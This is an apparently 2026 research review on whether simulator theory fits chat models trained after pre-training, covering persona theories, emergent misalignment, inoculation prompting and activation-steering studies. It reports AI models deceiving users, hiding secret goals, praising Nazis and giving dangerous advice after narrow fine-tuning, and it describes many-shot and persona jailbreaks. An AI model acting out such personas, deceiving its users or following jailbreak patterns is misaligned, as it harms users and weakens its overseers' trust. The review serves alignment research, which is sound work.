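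Other evaluations from 2026 also found limits. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two case studies and contrasts such research with narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it sets for employees.

Language models have become much better at formal work since Demski's complaint. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can check proofs with software, but alignment theorists have no similar tool for checking whether a definition captures the right idea.

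Dupuis and janus expected that delegating work to agents would help little until the agents were close to being dangerous. Delegation now helps a good deal, while agents still need supervision and fail at many whole projects. Agents are therefore already useful but not yet able to take control, though nobody knows how long this period will last.

### Trials of people working with AI

These results concern agents working mostly alone. To find out what a person adds, researchers would need to compare people and AI working together with each working separately, and one half of that comparison is now hard to make.

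In a trial with data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the result, allowing for the variation usually seen between trials in medicine and economics. It puts the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%, and finds that the data are also compatible with large speed-ups.

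METR began a larger trial that August but came to distrust its data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who expected to gain the most from AI were presumably the most likely to decline, which would make it look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once. *Cyborg evals* quotes a further finding that 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

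METR's newer design avoids the problem by giving every participant an AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows how much a better model helps a person with that task, but not what the person contributes.

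The trials also used post-trained models on programming work, where proponents of cyborgism claim no advantage. The word "cyborg" has also changed meaning: *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes measuring "cyborg (human+AI)" completion times, using the word for an engineer with a coding agent, which is close to the arrangement that Dupuis and janus wanted to avoid. It estimates that testing each new model on fifty one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000.

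A trial of the original proposal needn't cost much more. It could randomly assign alignment researchers to a base model in Loom, a chat model or no model. Judges who didn't know which group each idea came from would then rate the ideas. Rating would be the hard part, because alignment researchers often disagree about whether an idea is good, whereas timing a script is easy.

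## Whether the simulator view fits models trained to chat

Most language model users now use chat models, but janus wrote *Simulators* about base models. The argument that a base model has no aims of its own depends on how pre-training scores predictions. Post-training scores something different, so the argument doesn't directly apply to chat models.

### What changes when replies earn a reward

RLHF has no existing document to predict. It rewards the model for whole replies that the model has written itself.

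In the earlier example, log-loss was lowest when the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.7. Now suppose the model writes the word itself, earning one point for "yes" and nothing for "no". If it writes "yes" with probability q, its average reward is q, which is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes it to write "yes" every time.

Training at this stage also reinforces an opening sentence that leads to a popular ending, so janus's claim that training is "consequence-blind" does not hold here. This does not show whether chat models have learned goals of their own in this way.

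Developers often limit the change with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training gives each reply y a probability proportional to:

P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here P₀(y) is the reply's probability before reinforcement learning, and r(y) is its reward. In the example, the probability of "yes" rises from 70% to 86% if β is 1 and to 99.7% if β is 0.2.

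This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward acting as the evidence. A defender of simulator theory can therefore describe the trained model as the original predictor, conditioned on the reply being one raters would like. But the formula covers only the output of an ideally trained model, which a network could produce either by simulating a helpful character or by pursuing high scores.

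### Mode collapse

janus described some effects of further training shortly before ChatGPT came out. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which Conjecture published on 8 November 2022, compares the GPT-3 base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that follows instructions. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", the base model gave a wide range of answers. text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. janus called this "mode collapse", after a common fault in GANs.

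Some narrowing of a model's outputs is deliberate. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, a useful assistant should say "probably" every time, whereas a predictor of forum replies might write "yes" four times in five. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to make its model favour particular random numbers. When janus asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. The favourite changed with the prompt and usually got between 10% and 70% of the probability. The model favoured particular numbers even when the prompt described the number as the roll of a fair die.

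The same collapse appeared in fiction. When janus had text-davinci-002 continue a story about a lawyer acting for a Google chatbot, the lawyer kept walking out soon after the story began. In another test, janus rewrote part of the answer about bugs. The model followed the edit for a while, then usually returned to nearly the same ending. janus called such endings "attractors".

Raising the temperature, an obvious remedy, made little difference at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into gibberish. This happens because a temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one token has 99% of the probability, a sensible alternative has 0.5%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.5%. At a temperature of 1.9, the nonsensical tokens together get about 91%, while the sensible alternative still has only about 0.5%.

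janus concluded that text-davinci-002 was no longer "an engine for rendering consistent worlds". Where it collapsed, it seemed to behave more like a goal-directed agent than a simulator, though janus didn't yet know what this meant.

janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but then learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and apologised in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* for spreading the mistake. OpenAI soon disclosed that it had fine-tuned the model on human-written answers and on model-written answers that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike said the model-written answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their habits by imitation, but OpenAI didn't say how it had trained them.

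Conjecture's follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF training. The preference for 97 disappeared, and on some prompts the RLHF model's output was more varied than a base model's. Readers also pointed out that both instruction-following models came from code-davinci-002, not from the base model in janus's main comparison. That comparison had therefore mixed the effects of fine-tuning with the differences between two base models.

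Even so, RLHF does seem to narrow a model's output. The follow-up acknowledges that GPT-4's probabilities became less accurate after RLHF. One commenter, who had generated a lot of poetry with these models, found text-davinci-003 much narrower than its predecessor. It kept rhyming even after being told not to. The commenter suspected that Conjecture had measured the wrong thing, since a model can have many choices at each token and still end every story with a wedding party, as one overtrained model did.

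Mode collapse is therefore poor evidence that a chat model has become an agent. OpenAI produced a clear case of it by training a model to imitate a fixed set of answers, without rewarding it for the consequences of its own output. A simulator trained on a narrow range of texts would also produce a narrow range of texts. The lawyer story is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI's training examples probably contained nothing like it.

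### One character, or nobody behind the character

Scott Alexander first thought that RLHF turned GPT from a simulator into something like a good oracle or genie. He changed his mind because of nostalgebraist's description of ChatGPT as GPT simulating a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that GPT can only simulate, and that after RLHF it "only ever simulates one character". In his view, ChatGPT's true statement that it is a machine learning model comes about in the same way as a claim to be Darth Vader would if trainers had rewarded that.

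This account implies that any goals in a chat model's output belong to the Assistant. Taken literally, "only ever" also implies that the model has lost its other characters, which is wrong because chat models readily write dialogue for villains. Alexander's claim is more accurate as a description of the character a user meets by default.

Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot is role-play "all the way down" and that the model underneath has no authentic voice. In their view, a jailbreak shows only that the model can also play unpleasant characters, though some users think it exposes the model's real personality. They compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, who works out the character while speaking.

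Their view predicts that a model's preferences should change with the role it plays, so the Assistant's dislike of a task should have no effect when the same model writes the user's lines. However, they restrict their argument to base models prompted to act as chatbots. They mention reinforcement learning mainly as a way to reduce harmful output, though it also makes the model somewhat less creative. A contrary result from a chat model would therefore limit how far we can extend the argument, but it wouldn't refute it.

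### An Assistant with little to go on

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, asks what the Assistant was a simulation of. The first developers to build one had a model predict what a helpful AI assistant would write next, at a time when no such assistant existed and the training text contained no examples of one. Their instructions and sample conversations gave the character good manners but hardly specified the rest of it. nostalgebraist thinks that models fill the gap partly from what people write about AI. As text about real chatbots gets into later training data, each generation of the Assistant has more to draw on.

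Unlike Alexander's account, this one predicts that traits nobody trained should resemble existing writing about AI. For example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Anthropic is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but Bostrom's readers had been writing about it for years. The prompt required a secret goal, so the example shows where the model found one but doesn't show that it already had one.

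Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with nearly all of *the void*. He doubted one practical implication, that discussing possible alignment failures in public substantially affects how later models behave.

### Kulveit's three layers

Kulveit (2024), in *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, gives the Assistant a more permanent place in the model. Kulveit, an alignment researcher, distinguishes three layers in models such as Claude, which developers have trained to have a particular character:

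- Surface: almost automatic responses to certain words or topics, such as stock refusals and disclaimers.
- Character: stable traits and intentions. Near the end of *The Lord of the Rings*, Gandalf is very unlikely to call magic a superstition and urge Gondor to industrialise. Claude is similarly unlikely to act out of character.
- Predictive ground: the general ability to predict text, which covers the user as well as the Assistant.

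Deeper layers can override shallower ones. When a user mentions that life seems pointless, the surface layer may first produce a standard recommendation to seek help. Once the user has explained more, the character layer may produce a thoughtful philosophical discussion. The predictive ground can also override the character layer. In a "many-shot" jailbreak, the prompt contains a long series of invented conversations in which an AI complies with harmful requests, and the model eventually continues the pattern by complying too.

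Shanahan and colleagues treat the Assistant as one role among many. Kulveit thinks it persists under other roles, so when Claude plays Socrates, the result still sounds like Claude. In a later review of the post, Kulveit compared this to people, who can imagine many characters but have a default one that can steer their underlying thinking. If Kulveit is right, the Assistant's traits should show up in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

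Kulveit presents the three-layer model as a rough guide based on long conversations, mostly with Claude, which also helped write the post. Kulveit acknowledges that researchers have no tools to verify this kind of psychology and that the theory may be self-fulfilling. The conversations may not show that the layers exist, since a language model that can play any character can also play one with three layers.

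### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues tried to state the shared idea precisely enough to examine it. Their persona selection model has four parts:

1. Pre-training teaches a model a probability distribution over personas. This includes different hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates the distribution, with each training example serving as evidence about the Assistant.
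3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation itself affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine what the AI does. To predict its behaviour, we should ask what the Assistant would do, as the model represents that character.

The theory is compatible with a model learning new abilities in post-training. For example, no persona in the pre-training text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, but the model can learn that the Assistant knows it. The theory is also compatible with the model breaking character or simulating the Assistant badly. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered no and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to combine two conflicting traits of the Assistant, knowing arithmetic and tending to say no to such questions.

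That is possible, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour counts as a failed attempt at human-like behaviour, few observations can count against it. A commenter complained that personas could have explained much of the evidence even if it had come out the other way, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. Marks disagreed, citing a model that researchers had trained to use nineteenth-century bird names. It began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and Marks saw no way to present the opposite result as support for the theory.

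### Whether fine-tuning is conditioning

Marks and colleagues also discuss a more stringent claim, that fine-tuning a model amounts to conditioning it. For any input x, a base model implicitly has a distribution over hypotheses h about the context, such as what sort of author wrote x. Fine-tuning the model to answer x with y raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted y and lowers the weight of those that predicted something else. The update is similar to Bayes' rule, in which the new weight of h is proportional to:

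P(h) × P(y | x, h)

The fine-tuned model then predicts text using the new weights. If this description were exactly right, a chat model would still be only a predictor, and simulator theory would apply to it unchanged.

An example from Marks and colleagues, with made-up numbers, shows what the claim implies. A company wants its Assistant to keep its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, secret. It could train the model to say "I do not have a system prompt", which is false. Suppose the model starts with a 95% probability that the Assistant is honest and 5% that it is a liar. An honest Assistant would give the false answer with probability 0.01 and a liar with probability 0.5. After the update, the probability of a liar is:

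(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

The company could instead train the model to say that it can't disclose the prompt. If an honest Assistant would say this with probability 0.5 and a liar with probability 0.3, the probability that the Assistant is honest rises to about 97%. One training example changes a real network much less than this, but Marks and colleagues recommend the open refusal for the same reason.

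They think the exact claim is too strong for the evidence. Bayes' rule can't give any weight to a hypothesis that started with none, yet post-training seems to teach models some new things. Guo and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that language models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in pre-training data, which suggests fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities. But Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

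### What else in the model might have goals

The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in a chat model. This matters a great deal for safety. If it is the only source, developers can concentrate on giving the Assistant good intentions. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities:

- Shoggoth: the model itself has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask, which it might take off. The name comes from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.
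- Router: post-training has created a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Each persona behaves like a character, but the switching can serve a goal that none of them has.
- Actor: another human-like persona is playing the Assistant, and may distort the part for its own purposes.
- Author: the model simulates a whole story in which the Assistant appears. The plot might corrupt the Assistant, although the Assistant never planned it.
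- Operating system: the model has no goals, and runs the Assistant as the laws of physics "run" a person. This is janus's 2022 picture, extended to chat models.

The router is the least familiar of these, and Marks and colleagues explain it with the example of a model that has two personas. Alice's knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob's stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would honestly answer that he doesn't know. In that case, someone who searched the model for signs of a lying persona would find none, but the user would still be deceived.

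### The coin flips and other tests

Marks and colleagues looked for signs of the Assistant outside conversations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, and it continued the line as part of a computer notebook file, as a base model might. They consider this evidence against strong shoggoth views, because one might expect an agent in charge of the whole model to show its goals outside chats too. The evidence is fairly weak, since such an agent would have nothing to gain from a request for a cat poem.

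The coin-flip experiment produced a more surprising result. In the prompt, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, which is among the model's most preferred tasks, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply, which is among its least preferred. The prompt ends just as the user is about to say how the coin landed, so the model has to continue the user's sentence rather than speak as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

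Marks and colleagues repeated this with every pairing of five preferred and five dispreferred tasks, each with heads and tails both ways round, for a total of 50 prompts. They counted only the probabilities of heads and tails. Sonnet 4.5 consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%, so post-training must have caused the bias.

In the published example, the dispreferred task was also harmful. The model might have learned to avoid text that leads to harmful content, without any preference about which task comes next. This is plausible because in another test outside a chat, Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it was given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax. Coin flips between two harmless tasks, one of which the model prefers, would help distinguish the two explanations.

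Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a network's internal activity down into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Most features work in much the same way before and after post-training. Minder and colleagues (2025), whom Marks and colleagues cite, found that under 1% were specific to the post-trained model. These features often relate to refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. A small share of features can still have a large effect on behaviour, for example by making the model refuse a request, so the figure doesn't measure how much the model has changed.

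Almost every account can explain these results:

| Account | Ordinary continuations outside chats | The biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| One character (Alexander) | A problem if taken literally | The model writes the user's line somewhat as the Assistant would |
| Role-play (Shanahan and colleagues) | Expected | Unexpected, but outside the scope of their argument |
| Three layers (Kulveit) | The predictive ground is at work | The character affects text beyond its own lines |
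| Shoggoth | The model has no reason to act on its goals | The model itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's |
| Author | Expected, since there is no story about the Assistant | The model predicts stories that go the Assistant's way |
| Operating system | Expected | The Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters |

The last three explanations of the coin come from Marks and colleagues, and the other entries follow from each account's claims. *The void* is missing from the table because it concerns where the Assistant's traits come from, which neither test examines. The results count against the idea that a chat model is purely a predictor of the pre-training text, because the coin should then have been fair. Marks and colleagues agree that the results give little evidence for one view over another.

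### Tests since February 2026

Later in 2026, *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* took up a related question by having two open models write the user's side of a conversation. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B could continue in a user's voice, even in broken English, and it gave dangerous details more readily in that voice than in the Assistant's. But the users it wrote tended to lapse into "Hmm" and "Okay, I'm trying to figure out", the style Qwen uses when it reasons before answering. Google's Gemma 4 31B could hardly play a user at all. It either repeated a single word endlessly or switched to the Assistant's voice and offered to help.

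These trials were informal and covered two models, but they suggest that how well the simulator view fits a chat model depends on its training. The operating system view fits Qwen fairly well, with some leakage from the Assistant. It fits Gemma badly, because Gemma can no longer simulate the other speaker in a conversation, and that ability is much of the reason to call a model a simulator. The post suggests that Gemma probably lost it through heavier post-training.

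On 30 April 2026, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reported a more controlled test of whether the same Qwen model predicts what the character Qwen would say or simply acts as Qwen, using everything it has learned. The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. One such claim was about the role of lipoic acid in a chemical reaction in the body. A predictor should repeat Qwen's mistake when the system prompt calls it Qwen, and give the right answer when the prompt calls it Claude. A model that simply acts as a helpful Qwen should give the right answer in both cases.

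The model made the mistake only moderately more often as Qwen. It made the mistake much less often when the false belief could harm the user, such as a claim that a toxic gas forms only at high temperatures. When the documents were in the prompt instead of the training data, the model accepted that Qwen held the belief but didn't make the mistake itself.

In another experiment, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and told it that Qwen's knowledge ends in October 2024. A pure predictor of Qwen should have claimed not to know those facts. The model refused only 5% or 6% of the time when the prompt called it Qwen, compared with 2% when the prompt called it Claude and 0% with no system prompt. When the prompt asked it to role-play Qwen, it refused 17% of the time.

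The researchers had thought a much stronger effect was plausible, and they called the result negative. Even the moderate effect might instead have arisen because the model treated "You are Qwen" as an instruction to imitate Qwen. The difference between harmless and harmful beliefs is also evidence against a neutral simulator, which should copy both kinds of mistake equally well. That difference fits an actor with values of its own, or Kulveit's character layer, somewhat better. The researchers tested only one fairly small model and suggest repeating the test on a larger one.

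### More reinforcement learning

All these accounts except the shoggoth assume that post-training mostly reuses what pre-training taught. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, post-training may bring out existing abilities more than it creates new ones. Second, a network that can already simulate goal-directed people has an easy way to produce a helpful Assistant, so there is little reason for training to build another source of goals. They compare this reuse to evolution, which turned the same forelimb into arms, wings and flippers instead of growing new limbs from nothing.

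Neither reason is guaranteed to hold. AlphaZero learned chess without any human examples, so reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without personas. Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows. The second might fail if developers train models for work that no human-like character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from their sensor readings.

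*The Persona Selection Model* reports that its account had not seemed any less useful during 2025, even though post-training grew that year. This is an impression, but it comes from people who work closely with the models. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* (2026), however, nostalgebraist writes that Assistants seem to be getting less coherent as models become more capable, whereas older chat models now look strikingly mode-collapsed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds that post-training ties a model to the Assistant only loosely. If the character is becoming less coherent, asking what the Assistant would do will be less helpful for predicting a model's behaviour.

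In a comment, Kulveit praised the persona selection post's discussion of the evidence but called the model a nice summary of cyborgist views from about two years earlier, one or two years behind the best current understanding. Kulveit also thought it didn't fit character-trained models well and that the router was a poor example of a position between the two extremes. Others replied that the coin flips were new and that the post cited recent work. When someone asked what to read to catch up, one answer was that people mostly learn about the newer ideas by talking in person. This makes those ideas hard for outsiders to assess.

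The objection about character training is the most substantial part of the complaint, and the later tests give it some support. If the Assistant's values affect what the model writes for other speakers and which of its own supposed mistakes it repeats, then the Assistant is more than a character run by a neutral simulator.

Another commenter expected reinforcement learning to go further and break down the distinction between the Assistant and the model. The commenter thought that heavy training on long tasks gradually distorts the original character, for instance by stretching the meaning of "honest" until it no longer gets in the way of finishing the task. On this view, it remains the same Assistant throughout, with no hidden agent taking over, but it comes to resemble nobody in the pre-training text. Marks asked whether this was like the forelimbs of different animals, which share an origin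 but have become very different, and the commenter agreed.

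## Experiments on personas in trained assistants

If post-training selects a character that the model learned in pre-training, then training an assistant to do one thing should also change its other behaviour to fit the sort of person who does that thing. The best-known evidence for this came from an accidental discovery in 2025.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the reply didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

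They also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. It also mattered whether the user had asked for it.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give such a reply to such a request. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is conscientious and 1% that it is malicious. A conscientious Assistant would slip in a security flaw with probability 0.001 and a malicious one with probability 0.3. The probability of malice after one example is:

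(0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.75

If the user had asked for insecure code and both characters would comply with probability 0.9, the probability of malice would stay at 1%.

This calculation leaves out careless programmers, who also write insecure code and are much more common than malicious ones. The persona explanation works only if the model interprets the flaws as deliberate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about this. The team, at OpenAI, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, which more often led to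 satirical answers. This is roughly what one would expect under the persona explanation if subtly wrong advice resembles a deceiver's and absurd advice resembles a comedian's.

Wang and colleagues also found the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, which gave the model no bad text to imitate. In its reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or DAN, a character from well-known jailbreaks.

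A later experiment by Betley and others gives more direct evidence for personas. The training data included 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question came with an instruction to use an unusual answer format. When a prompt included that instruction, the trained GPT-4.1 often gave its name as Hitler and also gave misaligned answers to other questions. Each of the 90 answers was harmless on its own, so the model must have combined them into a description of one person.

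### Inoculation prompting

If the context of a bad reply determines what the model learns about the Assistant, developers can change the context and keep the reply. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to request the unwanted trait in every training example, then removed the prompt for testing.

In a simple demonstration, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included the inoculation "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

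They then used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the training prompt for three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of a model cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment from all three. The result for the tastes dataset is hard to explain on the persona reading, because strange taste in music is poor evidence of malice. One could say that the answers sound like somebody trying to annoy people, but few would have predicted that beforehand.

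The wording of the prompt matters. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors failed. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. So the model's knowledge of a character can help inoculate it, but not reliably.

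The researchers' own explanation of inoculation doesn't require characters. If the prompt already makes the model likely to write Spanish, the Spanish answers are less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This agrees with the Bayesian calculation, where a reply that every character would give doesn't change the probability of any of them. But the explanation applies equally well to a habit like writing in capital letters, so the success of inoculation is only weak evidence for personas.

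The models inoculated against malice also kept writing insecure code without the prompt. If they had learned that the Assistant writes bad code only when told to be evil, they should have stopped. Inoculation mainly prevented the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

### Misalignment in particular contexts

Dubiński and colleagues found that several methods that appear to remove misalignment leave it in place for prompts that resemble the training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when the prompt said the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

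Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o seemed well behaved until a system prompt asked it to write its answers as Python strings. With that prompt, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Even after training on the teaching dataset, which Betley's team had used as a harmless control, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompt also mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect.

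Inoculation has the same weakness. A repeat of the Hitler experiment used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the training prompt. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler, while uninoculated models did so 31% of the time. With the training prompt, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts. This fits simulator theory, in which characters always depend on the prompt. But the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the Hitler persona reappear in many answers. A predictor responding to the meaning of the instruction should have avoided the persona. The shared words seem to have mattered more than their meaning, so part of the effect is probably a shallow association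 between prompts and behaviour.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when every reply in the training data was appropriate in its original context. Checking training examples one at a time may therefore miss the problem.

### Finding and using a direction

To see whether such changes involve characters from pre-training, researchers look at a model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for each token. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in this space. The usual way to find one is to compare two sets of replies:

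1. Have the model answer many questions with a system prompt that tells it to be evil, and again with one that tells it to be kind.
2. Record the activations at one layer while it writes, and average them separately for the two prompts.
3. Subtract the kind average from the evil average. The result is an arrow pointing from kind to evil.
4. To monitor a new reply, calculate how far its activations lie along the arrow.
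5. To steer the model, add a multiple of the arrow to its activations as it writes, or subtract one to push it the other way.

For example, if a layer has only two numbers, with an evil average of (3, 1) and a kind average of (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so only the first number matters for this trait. Adding this difference to an activation of (1, 4) gives (3, 4). The second number, which may represent the subject of the conversation, doesn't change.

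Runjin Chen and colleagues used this approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a trait's vector caused the corresponding behaviour. Marks and colleagues stress the paper's finding that prompts and fine-tuning move a model along the same vectors, which supports the idea that fine-tuning resembles conditioning. The "evil" vector could also be broken down into features for subjects such as insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which were active on pre-training text about those subjects.

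### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues searched for the trait instead of choosing it in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pre-training text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after training the model on bad advice, and shortlisted the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.

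An increase doesn't show that a feature causes anything, so the researchers tested each feature by steering with it. They kept the ten that most strongly made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the misaligned models better behaved when subtracted. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

They called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for sarcasm in fiction. The sarcasm-in-fiction feature was more active in models trained on absurdly wrong advice. Those models also gave more satirical answers.

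Monitoring the feature could give developers an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was malicious, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and when 75% was bad for code.

This is the most direct evidence that emergent misalignment uses characters from pre-training, and it is stronger than a correlation because steering changed the behaviour. But steering with one feature didn't exactly reproduce any of the misaligned models. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual mistakes.

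### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* applies the method to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters ranging from a consultant to a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies per character. The researchers discarded replies that were out of character, averaged the activations for each character, and looked for the directions along which the characters differed most.

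The most important direction was very similar in all three models. It had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and figures such as bards and ghosts at the other. The Assistant lay close to the professional end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for the other characters.

Steering a model away from the Assistant persona made it adopt other roles more fully. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

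In the test most relevant to simulator theory, the researchers took the axis from two chat models, added it to the corresponding base models, and had the base models continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. This suggests that post-training built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters and later associated it with being an AI.

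The researchers also simulated long conversations, with other AI models playing the users. The three models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted a reply's position on the axis well, but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly. "Drift" may therefore be a slightly misleading word, since the model mostly responds to what the user has just written.

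Distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Characters other than the Assistant aren't necessarily dangerous, though. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To keep a model near its usual character, the researchers used "activation capping", which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

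Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the activation's current position along the axis, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3v to raise the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, the formula changes nothing. For Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests.

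The axis misses much of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, since even all the character directions together explained only 19% to 34% of it. None of the models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning in the tests, so the results may not apply to assistants trained with much more reinforcement learning.

### Reused and new representations

The main limit of this evidence is that current methods may find representations a model learned from human writing more easily than ones it developed during post-training. Marks and colleagues compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. If the older representations are easier to interpret, researchers will mostly report reuse even when much else has changed.

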